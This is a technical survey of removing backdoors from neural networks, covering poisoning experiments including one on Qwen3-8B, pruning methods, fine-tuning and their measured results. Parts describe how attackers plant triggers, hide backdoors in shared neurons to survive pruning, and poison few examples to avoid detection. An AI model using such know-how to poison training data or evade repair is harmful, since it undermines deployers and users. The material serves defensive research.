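*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples to a contaminated dataset can strengthen the poison's effect. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small handwritten-digit classifier on a set that included 500 poisoned examples, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The set also contained unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as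 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels, that figure rose to 60.5%, while at most 0.3% of unpatched digits were classified as 7s. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2%.

They saw a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a language model. They told one copy of it to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists that a copy without the German instruction had written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time.

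Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show the model what to blame. The task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, and the model attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule that out. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N the number of clean ones and q, between 0 and 1, how closely the two kinds match. With their illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives 0.76.

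The result does not show that fine-tuning on clean data strengthens an existing backdoor, because these experiments mixed poisoned and clean examples in the same training run, while a repair trains a finished model on clean examples only. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which later training on harmless data suppressed a model's bad behaviour on ordinary prompts but not on prompts resembling the original training, so the behaviour survived without becoming stronger.

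A deployer repairing a model can't make a doubtful batch safe by diluting it with clean data of the same kind. Training a model on the batch alone and finding nothing wrong doesn't show that the batch is safe either. The effect needs a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples among 100,000 clean ones for Qwen3-8B, so a handful of bad examples may not produce it.

### Data from elsewhere, and repair without data

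A deployer may have no clean examples of the exact task but plenty from a related one. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that a backdoor in FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, weakened after further training on data from a related domain, such as 20,000 Amazon product reviews.

For image encoders, the evidence is mixed on whether the clean images should come from the original training set or the user's own task. Zhang and colleagues tested a repair that trains a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean images, using either images from the original training set or the same number from the user's task, which was reading house numbers. Against one attack, the attack success rate after repair was 10.38% with the original data and 32.32% with the task data. Against another attack on a different encoder, it was 23.19% with the original data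 and 4.99% with the task data.

Trusted data that resembles the inputs the model will receive in use also makes fine-pruning less likely to remove useful channels. If every trusted photograph shows a road sign in daylight, channels that help only at night will look dormant, and the team may prune them.

Synthetic examples could fill such gaps, but the deployer should not generate them with the suspect model or a close relative of it. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, lists containing only numbers still passed on a tendency to answer in German, and reading through them would not have revealed the problem. This kind of transfer generally happens only when the generator and the model trained on its output share a starting point, so an unrelated generator is safer.

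Some repair methods, such as Channel Lipschitz Pruning, need no examples. It removes the channels whose weights allow the largest changes in output, and it assumes that a trigger relies on those channels. Zhang and colleagues confirmed a link between these channels and the trigger in a classifier trained from scratch on poisoned data. In their tests with downloaded encoders, the link was much weaker, and no pruning threshold gave both low attack success and high accuracy.

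A deployer with a copy of the weights from before the poisoning can also move the model's weights part of the way back towards that copy. Xu and colleagues moved a language model 5% of the way, which cut attack success from 98% to 10% and slightly raised its test score. This requires knowing which earlier version was clean. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) describes a way to train a clean model on a poisoned dataset without extra clean data, but a deployer with only the weights can't use it.

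### Checking where the data came from

The deployer first checks that neither the model's supplier nor anyone who supplied its training data could have influenced the source of the examples. Photographs the deployer took pass this check easily. A public dataset may not, because the supplier could have trained on the same copy. If the deployer can see the training set, comparing file hashes finds exact duplicates, but finding resized or recompressed copies requires an image-similarity search. Chance overlap is a risk even in laboratory experiments. Xu and colleagues had to correct how they drew the defender's data, and they now choose it independently of the poisoned images.

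Next, the deployer should have people relabel the examples without seeing the existing labels. This undoes the simplest kind of poisoning, because a stickered stop sign labeled "stop" teaches the model to ignore the sticker.

Fresh labels do not help if the attacker changed only the image and left its correct label. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 people from three data-labelling companies to find the poisoned images in sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. The inspectors missed about 11% of the poisoned images when both image and label had been changed, but more than 86% when only the image had been changed. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. Inspection is therefore no substitute for an independent source, though the task may be easier with full-sized photographs than with CIFAR-10's tiny images.

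The last check is whether the dataset has enough examples of rare classes. If a class makes up 0.5% of the inputs, a random sample of 2,500 will include about 12 examples of it, and the split above would leave two or three for testing. Fine-pruning could then make the model unable to recognise that class without anyone noticing, because the damage can be uneven, as it was in the traffic-sign repair by Song and colleagues. The deployer should set a minimum number of examples per class for each part of the split and collect more for any class that falls short. Sifted data needs particular attention because a method that keeps only the most typical images of each class may leave out unusual views, such as a sign partly hidden by snow.

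## Pruning: which neurons to remove and when to stop

Once the trusted dataset is ready, the deployer can start pruning, which uses only the ranking examples and involves no training. The deployer runs the model on those examples repeatedly, switching off more neurons each time.

### The 2018 algorithm

Liu and colleagues prune in five steps, treating each channel as one neuron.

1. Run every trusted input through the model.
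2. For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, average its activation over all those inputs.
3. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
4. Measure clean accuracy on the trusted data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

The score that decides the order of removal is

āₖ = (1/N) Σ aₖ(xᵢ)

where aₖ(xᵢ) is the activation of neuron k on trusted input xᵢ and N is the number of trusted inputs. A layer with 256 channels needs up to 256 accuracy measurements. With 500 ranking images that makes 128,000 runs of the model, which is still little work compared with training.

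The order of removal relies on neurons that respond only to the trigger, which Gu and colleagues had seen in their road-sign network. Liu and colleagues also found such neurons in a face-recognition network and a speech network. In the face network, several channels of the last convolutional layer had average activations that were near zero on ordinary faces and high on faces with the trigger.

### A ten-neuron example

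Suppose the last convolutional layer of a road-sign reader has ten neurons, and the model has the yellow-square backdoor. The table lists the first eight neurons in the order in which the deployer removes them. The deployer doesn't know the trigger, so they can measure only the two columns marked "visible".

| Neuron removed | Mean activation on trusted signs (visible) | Mean activation on stickered signs | Clean accuracy after removal (visible) | Attack success after removal |
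|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% | 95% |
| 1st | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90% | 95% |
| 2nd | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90% | 95% |
| 3rd | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% | 95% |
| 4th | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% | 95% |
| 5th | 0.02 | 2.40 | 90% | 50% |
| 6th | 0.03 | 1.90 | 90% | 4% |
| 7th | 0.35 | 0.33 | 88% | 4% |
| 8th | 0.80 | 0.78 | 81% | 5% |

Removing the first four neurons changes nothing, because they are idle on every sign. The next two carry the backdoor, so removing them makes attack success collapse while clean accuracy stays at 90%. From the seventh on, the neurons help classify signs, so removing them lowers clean accuracy. If the limit is a loss of four points, removing the eighth neuron exceeds it. The deployer puts that neuron back and keeps the version with seven removed, which has 88% clean accuracy.

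The deployer measures 90% accuracy after each of the first six removals, so they can't tell which removals break the backdoor and which do nothing. Stopping after four removals would leave the backdoor at full strength. The only change the deployer can see is the fall in accuracy at the end. It is a usable stopping signal because the dormant neurons, including any that served the backdoor, are gone by then. A network that never had a backdoor could produce the same two visible columns, so the deployer can't learn from pruning whether there was a backdoor to remove.

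### Results on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues observed roughly these three phases in real networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and road signs. The face network identified 1,283 people and had a backdoor modelled on the glasses attack by Chen and colleagues. The speech network's trigger was a noise pattern that made it output the next digit up, and the attackers had added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones. The road-sign network had the untargeted backdoor. In each case, Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

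| Network | Clean accuracy before pruning | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% | 99% | 0% |
| Speech | 99.0% | 77% | 13% |
| Road signs | 84.9% | 98% | 35% |

Attack success dropped sharply only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, or 174 to 210 channels in a layer of 256. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point, so these networks had far more neurons than their tasks required. A cautious deployer who removed half of the layer's neurons would probably have left all three backdoors largely intact.

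The results are good for such a simple method, though they come from three networks with one trigger each. Because the road-sign attack was untargeted, part of the remaining 35% may be unrelated to the backdoor. However, the researchers could see the attack success curves when they reported results for a 4% limit, whereas a deployer has to choose the limit without them.

### Backdoors that share neurons with the ordinary task

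Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning and controls training can put the backdoor into neurons that the ordinary task also needs. The other neurons in the layer stay idle and act as decoys. They come first in the deployer's ranking, and removing them does not affect the backdoor.

In the face network that they attacked in this way, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both ordinary and triggered faces. In the other two networks, activity of both kinds was confined to about 15% of the layer for speech and 3% for road signs. Pruning alone then became very expensive:

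- On faces, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% when attack success began to drop.
- On speech, cutting attack success to 13% cost about 55 points of clean accuracy, compared with about four for the ordinary backdoor.
- On road signs, pruning reduced clean accuracy but attack success remained high.

This had little downside for the attacker. Before any pruning, the road-sign backdoor worked 90% of the time instead of 99%, and clean accuracy was about three points lower. The speech and face backdoors worked as well as before.

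Ranking neurons by their average activation on ordinary inputs can miss shared neurons, which are active on those inputs but also contribute to the backdoor. A trigger could switch off neurons that are normally active, or it could push a neuron's activation far above its usual level, since a ReLU has no upper limit. A neuron that averages 0.8 on ordinary signs and 3.0 on stickered ones would contribute to the backdoor, yet the deployer would remove it among the last. Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning to deal with such neurons.

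An attacker who can only tamper with the data can't arrange the neurons deliberately, but the overlap can arise anyway. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested clean-label backdoors, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The researchers pruned the second-to-last layer from the lowest firing rate upward, stopped at a loss of four points, and did not fine-tune afterwards. Attack success did not change in three combinations of dataset and network. The largest drops in the other combinations were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27, so they could easily be chance. The researchers attribute this to the network learning a clean-label trigger with the neurons that already process clean examples, so that no dormant neuron forms.

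Ordinary image classifiers show some overlap too. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed channels one at a time from ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor. They measured how much each removal raised the loss on clean images and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing some channels raised both losses. Pruning such a channel weakens the backdoor but also damages the ordinary task, and no ranking can avoid that trade-off as long as the deployer removes whole channels.

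### Ranking neurons by sensitivity

The ideal ranking would measure what the trigger does to each neuron. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this quantity the trigger-activated change:

TACₖ = average over x of ‖Fₖ(x with trigger) − Fₖ(x)‖

Here Fₖ(x) is the output of channel k on input x. In the ten-neuron example, the two backdoor neurons score 2.38 and 1.87, and no other neuron scores more than 0.02. A deployer can't compute this score without the trigger, but researchers can use it to check other rankings. Average activation and the alternatives below are substitutes for it.

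Adversarial Neuron Pruning looks for neurons that become harmful when their weights change slightly. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) reports that small weight changes damage a backdoored network more than a clean one. In most of the resulting errors, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer even though no trigger is present.

The invented neuron from the stop-sign example shows how this can happen. On an ordinary stop sign, its sum was 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Increasing its weights by half and halving its bias gives 0.4 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. The neuron is now active on a sign without a sticker and pushes the network towards "speed limit".

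To find such neurons, Wu and Wang give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1. They then solve

minimise over m: α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

where L is the loss on the trusted data, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies neuron by neuron. The maximum is over all relative changes δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary inputs. The second rewards masks that keep the network accurate even under the worst small change, which a sensitive neuron prevents unless its mask is low. At the end they remove every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

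On ResNet-18, with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, the method lowered average attack success over six backdoors from 97.6% to 1.2% without any fine-tuning, and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points. Without the second term, no mask came close to zero. Pruning by those masks could still remove the backdoor, but it reduced clean accuracy much more.

Bad settings can leave a backdoor partly working, and the deployer may not notice. Against one backdoor, searching for the worst change in a single step gave an attack success rate of 0.46% and a clean accuracy of 93.44%. Searching in ten steps raised these to 31.34% and 94.28%, so a deployer who compared only clean accuracy would pick the network from the ten-step search. Wu and Wang recommend tuning the settings on a backdoor that the deployer plants in a test network, and found that good values for one attack also worked for others.

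Zheng and colleagues proposed Channel Lipschitz Pruning, the data-free repair mentioned earlier, which measures sensitivity to the input instead. For each channel they compute σ(Wₖ), the spectral norm of its weights, which is the most that those weights can magnify a change in their input. They remove channel k if

σ(Wₖ) > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ over the layer, and u is usually 3 to 5. In an invented layer of 64 channels, suppose 62 have a norm of 1 and two have a norm of 4. The mean is 1.09, the standard deviation is 0.52 and the limit for u = 3 is 2.66, so the rule removes the two outliers. If 16 of the channels had a norm of 4, the limit would rise to 5.65 and the rule would remove none of them. It therefore suits backdoors that depend on a few extreme channels.

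On CIFAR-10 this reduced average attack success over seven backdoors from 98.72% to 2.81%, lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 points, and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. But a result from one network design is weak evidence about another, even when the designs are similar. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, ran it on PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18, and average attack success over eight backdoors was still 78.01%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning also did worse in their tests than in Wu and Wang's, with average attack success of 36.53%.

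### Ranking neurons by their weights

Lin and colleagues rank neurons by how much their weights change when the network unlearns its ordinary task. Unlearning is training in reverse. Each gradient step raises the loss on the trusted data, and the researchers continue until clean accuracy is down to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. They then compare the weights before and after:

NWCₖ = Σ |w′ₖᵢ − wₖᵢ|

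A neuron whose two weights move from 0.5 and 1.2 to 0.4 and 1.8 has a score of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Lin and colleagues then discard the unlearned network. In the original network, they take the 15% of neurons with the highest scores and set to zero the 70% of those neurons' weights that changed most.

The method works because the neurons that change most during this process are largely the ones that change most when the network unlearns poisoned data. In a comparison of several rankings against the trigger-activated change, the method's ranking picked out more of the right neurons than average activation, the spectral norm or the masks of Adversarial Neuron Pruning, whatever share of neurons was selected. However, the method can only find backdoor neurons that trusted inputs activate at least a little. As in fine-tuning, a neuron that is exactly zero on every trusted input gets no gradient, so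 its score is zero.

Zeroing these weights reduced attack success to 0.00% for all four backdoors where they report this stage separately. Clean accuracy fell from 91–94% to 80–84%. A ten-point loss is too large for most uses, so the method depends on the fine-tuning that follows.

Li and colleagues use the size of the weights. Engineers who prune networks to save memory usually remove channels with small weights, on the assumption that these matter least. Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor channel breaks this pattern, because it carries extra weight that contributes nothing to the ordinary task. They look for channels that are large but unimportant:

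minimise over m: L(m ⊙ w) + λ Σ mₖ‖wₖ‖

The second term penalizes each channel according to its size ‖wₖ‖, so a channel with large weights keeps a high mask only if clean accuracy depends on it. Some backdoor channels are too small for this to work. Li and colleagues therefore first unlearn the ordinary task, which shrinks the clean channels faster than the others. They also compute a second set of masks that marks the channels most important to clean accuracy, add the two sets, and remove the 30 channels with the lowest totals.

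With 500 clean images, average attack success across ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 fell to 4.03%, and average clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.2%. (Li and colleagues report an average clean accuracy of 94.42% for the unrepaired networks, which does not match their individual results.) Two attacks with better-hidden backdoors still succeeded 20.40% and 9.72% of the time.

The method was weaker when the attacker had poisoned less of the data. With 5,000 poisoned images, pruning reduced attack success to 0.47% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. With 250, attack success was 10.40% after pruning, and clean accuracy dropped by 6.6 points. For a backdoor that makes the model label each class as the next one, attack success was still 44.38% with 250 poisoned images. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who wants to avoid notice has good reason to poison few examples.

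### Methods from 2025

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, learn two opposite prunings of the same network. One should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task. The other should do the reverse. Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The number a decides which task the channel belongs to, and s decides how much the two tasks share it. Once training has pushed a clearly to one side, the masks are approximately

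| | Mask that removes the backdoor | Opposite mask |
|---|---|---|
| Channel assigned to the ordinary task (a above 0.5) | 1 | s |
| Channel assigned to the backdoor (a below 0.5) | s | 1 |

If s is near 1, the channel survives under both masks, which is how the method handles shared channels. If s is near 0, one of the masks removes it.

The deployer has no triggered images, so the method makes substitutes. For each trusted image, it searches for a change that alters the full network's prediction and produces the same new prediction from the network under the opposite mask. The opposite mask removes the channels essential to the ordinary task, so a change that still works probably depends on the backdoor. The method then adjusts a and s so that the network under the first mask gives the original prediction for the changed image. It alternates between these two steps.

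Dunnett and colleagues tested this on eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates, which makes 288 combinations. The table gives median results for different amounts of trusted data.

| Trusted images per class | Measure | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Invertible masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attack success | 29.5% | 51.4% | 5.6% |
| 2 | Reduction in clean accuracy | 3.2% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
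| 10 | Attack success | 6.0% | 25.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | Reduction in clean accuracy | 6.2% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| 100 | Attack success | 12.4% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| 100 | Reduction in clean accuracy | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% |

Of the seven pruning methods Dunnett and colleagues compared, invertible masks had the lowest median attack success rate. They were also better at restoring the right answer on triggered inputs, which is a stricter test because a model can lower the attack success rate by giving a different wrong answer. On small datasets, however, their median loss of clean accuracy was 17.3%, which would rule out many uses, so the table does not support the paper's description of the extra loss as marginal there. With ten images per class, the 2018 fine-pruning method came within 1.3 points of the masks' attack success rate and lost less clean accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues also cite their earlier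 survey, which found that later pruning methods rarely improved on fine-pruning consistently.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, argue that the older rankings fail because they agree poorly with the true trigger-activated change. They estimate that change directly, in the layer just before the final classification. For each class k, they find the smallest single shift s that moves every trusted input into that class:

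minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every input i and every other class j

Here x̂ᵢ is the layer's output on trusted input i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. A backdoor brings the attacker's class unusually close to all the others, so the shift for that class should be much smaller than the shifts for other classes. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the shift for the attacker's class closely matched the actual change the trigger caused in each neuron.

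Iwahana and colleagues use the shift to fine-tune the network, not to choose which neurons to remove, although a deployer could presumably rank neurons by it. The method relies on the attacker having a single target class. A backdoor that makes the network label each digit as the next one, like the one in the speech network, may leave no class that stands out.

Average activation also remains in use. In 2026, Yang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a vision-language model and ranked neurons by average activation, as in the 2018 method.

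### Which layer to prune

Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, with fewer neurons active for each input. Removing a neuron from a later layer has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. A small experiment by Wu and Wang supports this choice. In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the last of its two convolutional layers reduced attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer after it resulted in 4.42% attack success and 92.48% clean accuracy.

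Deeper networks offer more places for a backdoor, which is a reason to prune every layer. Wu and Wang believe their method did better than fine-pruning partly because it does this. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the two methods also rank neurons differently. Pruning every layer also means making many more decisions with the same trusted data. A deployer who ranks neurons by average activation can reasonably start with the last convolutional layer and move to earlier ones only if accuracy allows. Each layer needs its own ranking, because average activations in different layers are on different scales.

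### Whole channels or single weights

Pruning usually removes whole channels (neurons) because there are far fewer of them than individual weights. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons and about 11 million weights in ResNet-18, and a defender with 500 images can choose among a few thousand neurons far better than among millions of weights.

Pruning individual weights works better than pruning whole neurons if the backdoor shares channels with the ordinary task. Lin and colleagues compared the two methods, in each case pruning more neurons, wholly or partly, until attack success was at most 0.05%. Clean accuracy was 6 to 11 points higher when they zeroed only the most-changed weights in the selected neurons than when they zeroed those neurons completely. They needed the trigger to know when to stop, so a deployer without it should expect a less precise result.

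Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are not made mainly of convolutional channels, so Dunnett and colleagues instead pruned embedding dimensions, the individual numbers in the vector that represents each patch. On a traffic-sign dataset, this reduced median attack success to below 7% for two backdoors. For a third, whose trigger varies by image, the median remained between 67% and 74%.

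### When to stop

A limit on lost accuracy is the easiest rule for a deployer to apply, since it needs only trusted data and allows more pruning in networks with more spare capacity. The 2018 fine-pruning paper set the limit at 4%. Yang and colleagues tried pruning between 10% and 95% of neurons and kept the largest share that held performance within 2.5% of the starting level. A strict limit may stop the pruning before the backdoor neurons are gone, while a loose one leaves more lost accuracy for fine-tuning to recover.

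The measured drop in accuracy is approximate when the dataset is small. Suppose that, out of 500 images, pruning makes a network misclassify 30 it used to get right and correctly classify 10 it used to get wrong. The net loss is 20 images, or four percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. Stopping once accuracy has stayed below the limit over several removals is therefore safer than stopping at the first measurement that crosses it.

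Removing a fixed share of neurons is simpler and makes experiments easy to compare, but the right share depends on the network's design. Wu and Wang had to remove 5% of the neurons in ResNet-18 before attack success was low, while removing more than 5% from MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, badly damaged its clean accuracy. The fixed count of 30 channels that Li and colleagues used has the same drawback.

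A threshold on the score may carry over better from one network to another. In Wu and Wang's tests, any mask threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave high clean accuracy and low attack success in all four designs. The outlier rule of Zheng and colleagues carried over less well, since values of u between 3 and 4 suited most of their networks but VGG-16 needed about 9.

Published results can understate how much accuracy a deployer would lose by pruning. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, picks the threshold for Adversarial Neuron Pruning using attack success on the test set, which requires the trigger. They replaced this with a rule that never uses attack success and applied it to practically clean networks, which had at most ten poisoned images in their training data and no working backdoor. The average loss of accuracy rose from 2.49 points to 6.44 in networks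 trained with the *BadNets* recipe, and from 1.78 to 6.79 with the recipe for another attack. They had predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point. A deployer who uses published figures to set a limit on accuracy loss should first check whether the researchers used the trigger to decide when to stop.

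## Fine-tuning the pruned model: settings, results and what can remain

After pruning, the deployer fine-tunes the smaller network on the part of the trusted dataset reserved for this step. Whether fine-tuning weakens what remains of the backdoor depends on which weights the clean examples can change, and by how much.

### Why clean examples leave a dormant neuron alone

Gradient steps on ordinary signs leave the weights of the invented yellow-square neuron unchanged, because it is dormant on all of them. For a ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and activation a, whose output passes through a weight v to a neuron with weighted sum s, the gradients of the loss E are

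∂E/∂wᵢ = ∂E/∂a · xᵢ if z > 0, and 0 if z < 0

∂E/∂v = ∂E/∂s · a

Both are zero when the neuron is dormant. They could be nonzero on an image of a stickered sign, but the trusted dataset contains no such images. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of images, which is also zero for these weights, so a larger learning rate or more passes would not change them either.

Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step:

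w ← w − α(∂E/∂w + λw)

With a zero gradient, this becomes w ← (1 − αλ)w. The effect is small with the settings that Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used for CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned on 5% of the training images in batches of 64, which makes about 40 steps per pass. They made ten passes with λ = 0.0001, starting from α = 0.1 and dividing it by ten after every two passes. They also used a momentum of 0.9, which carries 90% of each step's movement into the next and can make the total up to ten times larger. The weight therefore shrinks by at most

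10 × 0.0001 × 80 × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.009

or 0.9%. The yellow-patch weight goes from 3 to about 2.97, and the activation on a stickered sign from 2.40 to about 2.38. Halving the weight would take nearly 80 such runs.

Fine-tuning can fail for the reason the gradient argument gives, but it won't necessarily, because in a real network it also changes the layers before and after the neuron. Changes to earlier layers may make the neuron active on ordinary images, and later layers may respond to it differently. This may be why fine-tuning alone completely removed the backdoor in the face network that Liu and colleagues tested, even though several of its channels were nearly dormant on ordinary faces.

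### What pruning adds

Pruning comes first and removes the dormant neurons that fine-tuning can't change. If the attacker has instead moved the backdoor into neurons that the ordinary task needs, Liu and colleagues expect fine-tuning to disable it, because those neurons are active on trusted inputs.

That expectation is less certain, because fine-tuning on clean images lowers the loss on those images but doesn't directly target the backdoor. Suppose a neuron is active on ordinary signs because of their red edges but also has a large weight for yellow patches. The yellow input is 0 on every ordinary sign, so by the first formula that weight's gradient is zero even though the neuron is active. Fine-tuning can still change the neuron's other weights, its bias and its outgoing weights, but these changes may or may not disable the trigger.

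Gradients can also be very small because the model already classifies the trusted images well. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied a CIFAR-10 network with the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. Fine-tuning for 100 passes over 5% of the training images reduced attack success only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and most weights in the last convolutional layer barely changed. The gradients at the start were small for all 512 neurons in that layer, and about the same for those that responded most to the trigger as for the rest. Pruning may help here too, because a network that has just lost accuracy has a higher loss and so larger gradients.

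### The 2018 results

Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and fine-pruning on all three of their networks. They attacked each network twice, once in the ordinary way and once as an attacker who expects pruning would.

| Network and attack | Clean accuracy, no repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Attack success, no repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
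| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary | 84.9% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The deployer has to choose a repair without knowing which attack it faces. To compare the choices, Liu and colleagues define the deployer's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate. For the speech network this gives:

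| | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning has higher utility than fine-tuning against either attack, so the deployer doesn't need to guess which one was used. An attacker who expects fine-pruning does best with the ordinary attack, which still leaves the deployer with a utility of 0.968. The measure weights a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success equally, which few deployers would. But fine-pruning loses only 0.2 points more accuracy than fine-tuning here and removes at least 41.5 more points of attack success, so a deployer would have to value a point of accuracy more than 200 times as highly as a point of attack success to prefer fine-tuning.

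By the same calculation, fine-pruning does better than fine-tuning on road signs, scoring 0.585 to −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.508 to 0.453 against the pruning-aware one. On faces the two repairs are practically equal. On speech, fine-tuning left the pruning-aware attacker's backdoor working 52% of the time, while fine-pruning removed it, although Liu and colleagues write that the two work equally well against such an attacker.

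The road-sign results are the weakest, with 29% and 37% attack success after fine-pruning. Liu and colleagues point out that this attack was untargeted, which makes the attacker's task easier because any wrong answer counts as a success. That probably explains only part of the remaining attack success, since the attack success rate with the sticker was only about 9% in the clean *BadNets* network.

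### Learning rate, number of passes and layers

Liu and colleagues say fine-tuning uses a smaller learning rate than the original training, but they give no figure. They continued until convergence, when further training brings no real improvement. Later experiments suggest that a small learning rate is a poor choice for removing a backdoor, though it makes sense for adapting a good model to new data.

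*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) tested fine-tuning without pruning on backdoored image classifiers at several learning rates. Over 100 passes through the data, attack success stayed high at a rate of 0.0001 and declined gradually at 0.001. At 0.1, the backdoor was gone after one pass, but clean accuracy also fell. A higher learning rate cannot change weights whose gradient is exactly zero, so it presumably works by changing the layers around the backdoor neurons.

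Sha and colleagues combine large and small learning rates in a schedule they call super-fine-tuning. The learning rate repeatedly rises from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After about ten passes through the data, they lower the peak to 0.001 to let the network settle. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of a Blended backdoor attack from 99.8% to 8.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 97.8% after 100 passes.

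That comparison used a clean copy of the entire training set, which a deployer rarely has. With 20% of the data, super-fine-tuning reduced the Blended backdoor's attack success rate to 4.4%, but with 10% the rate was 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 made the method work with 10% of the data. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, this cut attack success from 98.8% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10 it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A deployer with a small trusted dataset may need a high peak learning rate and have to accept a similar loss of accuracy.

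The number of passes seems to matter less than the learning rate. Zhu, Wei and colleagues made 100 passes and left most of the backdoor in place, while Sha and colleagues needed only one pass at a high learning rate.

Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor can depend on which layers it changes. Sha and colleagues adapted an encoder with a backdoor to a new image task. When they trained only a classifier on top of it, attack success was 99.8%. When they trained the whole model, attack success was 12.7% after one pass, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Similarly, in the Swedish road-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, part of the backdoor survived because the convolutional layers did not change. But training only the classifier is not always worse. It depends on how much poison the attacker used.

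### Backdoors planted with little poison

Sha and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% throughout. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) varied the rate from 0.5% to 20% and found that fine-tuning works reliably only on heavily poisoned models. The study tested four attacks on CIFAR-10, with learning rates chosen to keep clean accuracy at around 92%. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, training only the final classifier reduced attack success to below 5% and did better than training the whole network. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, neither approach worked reliably.

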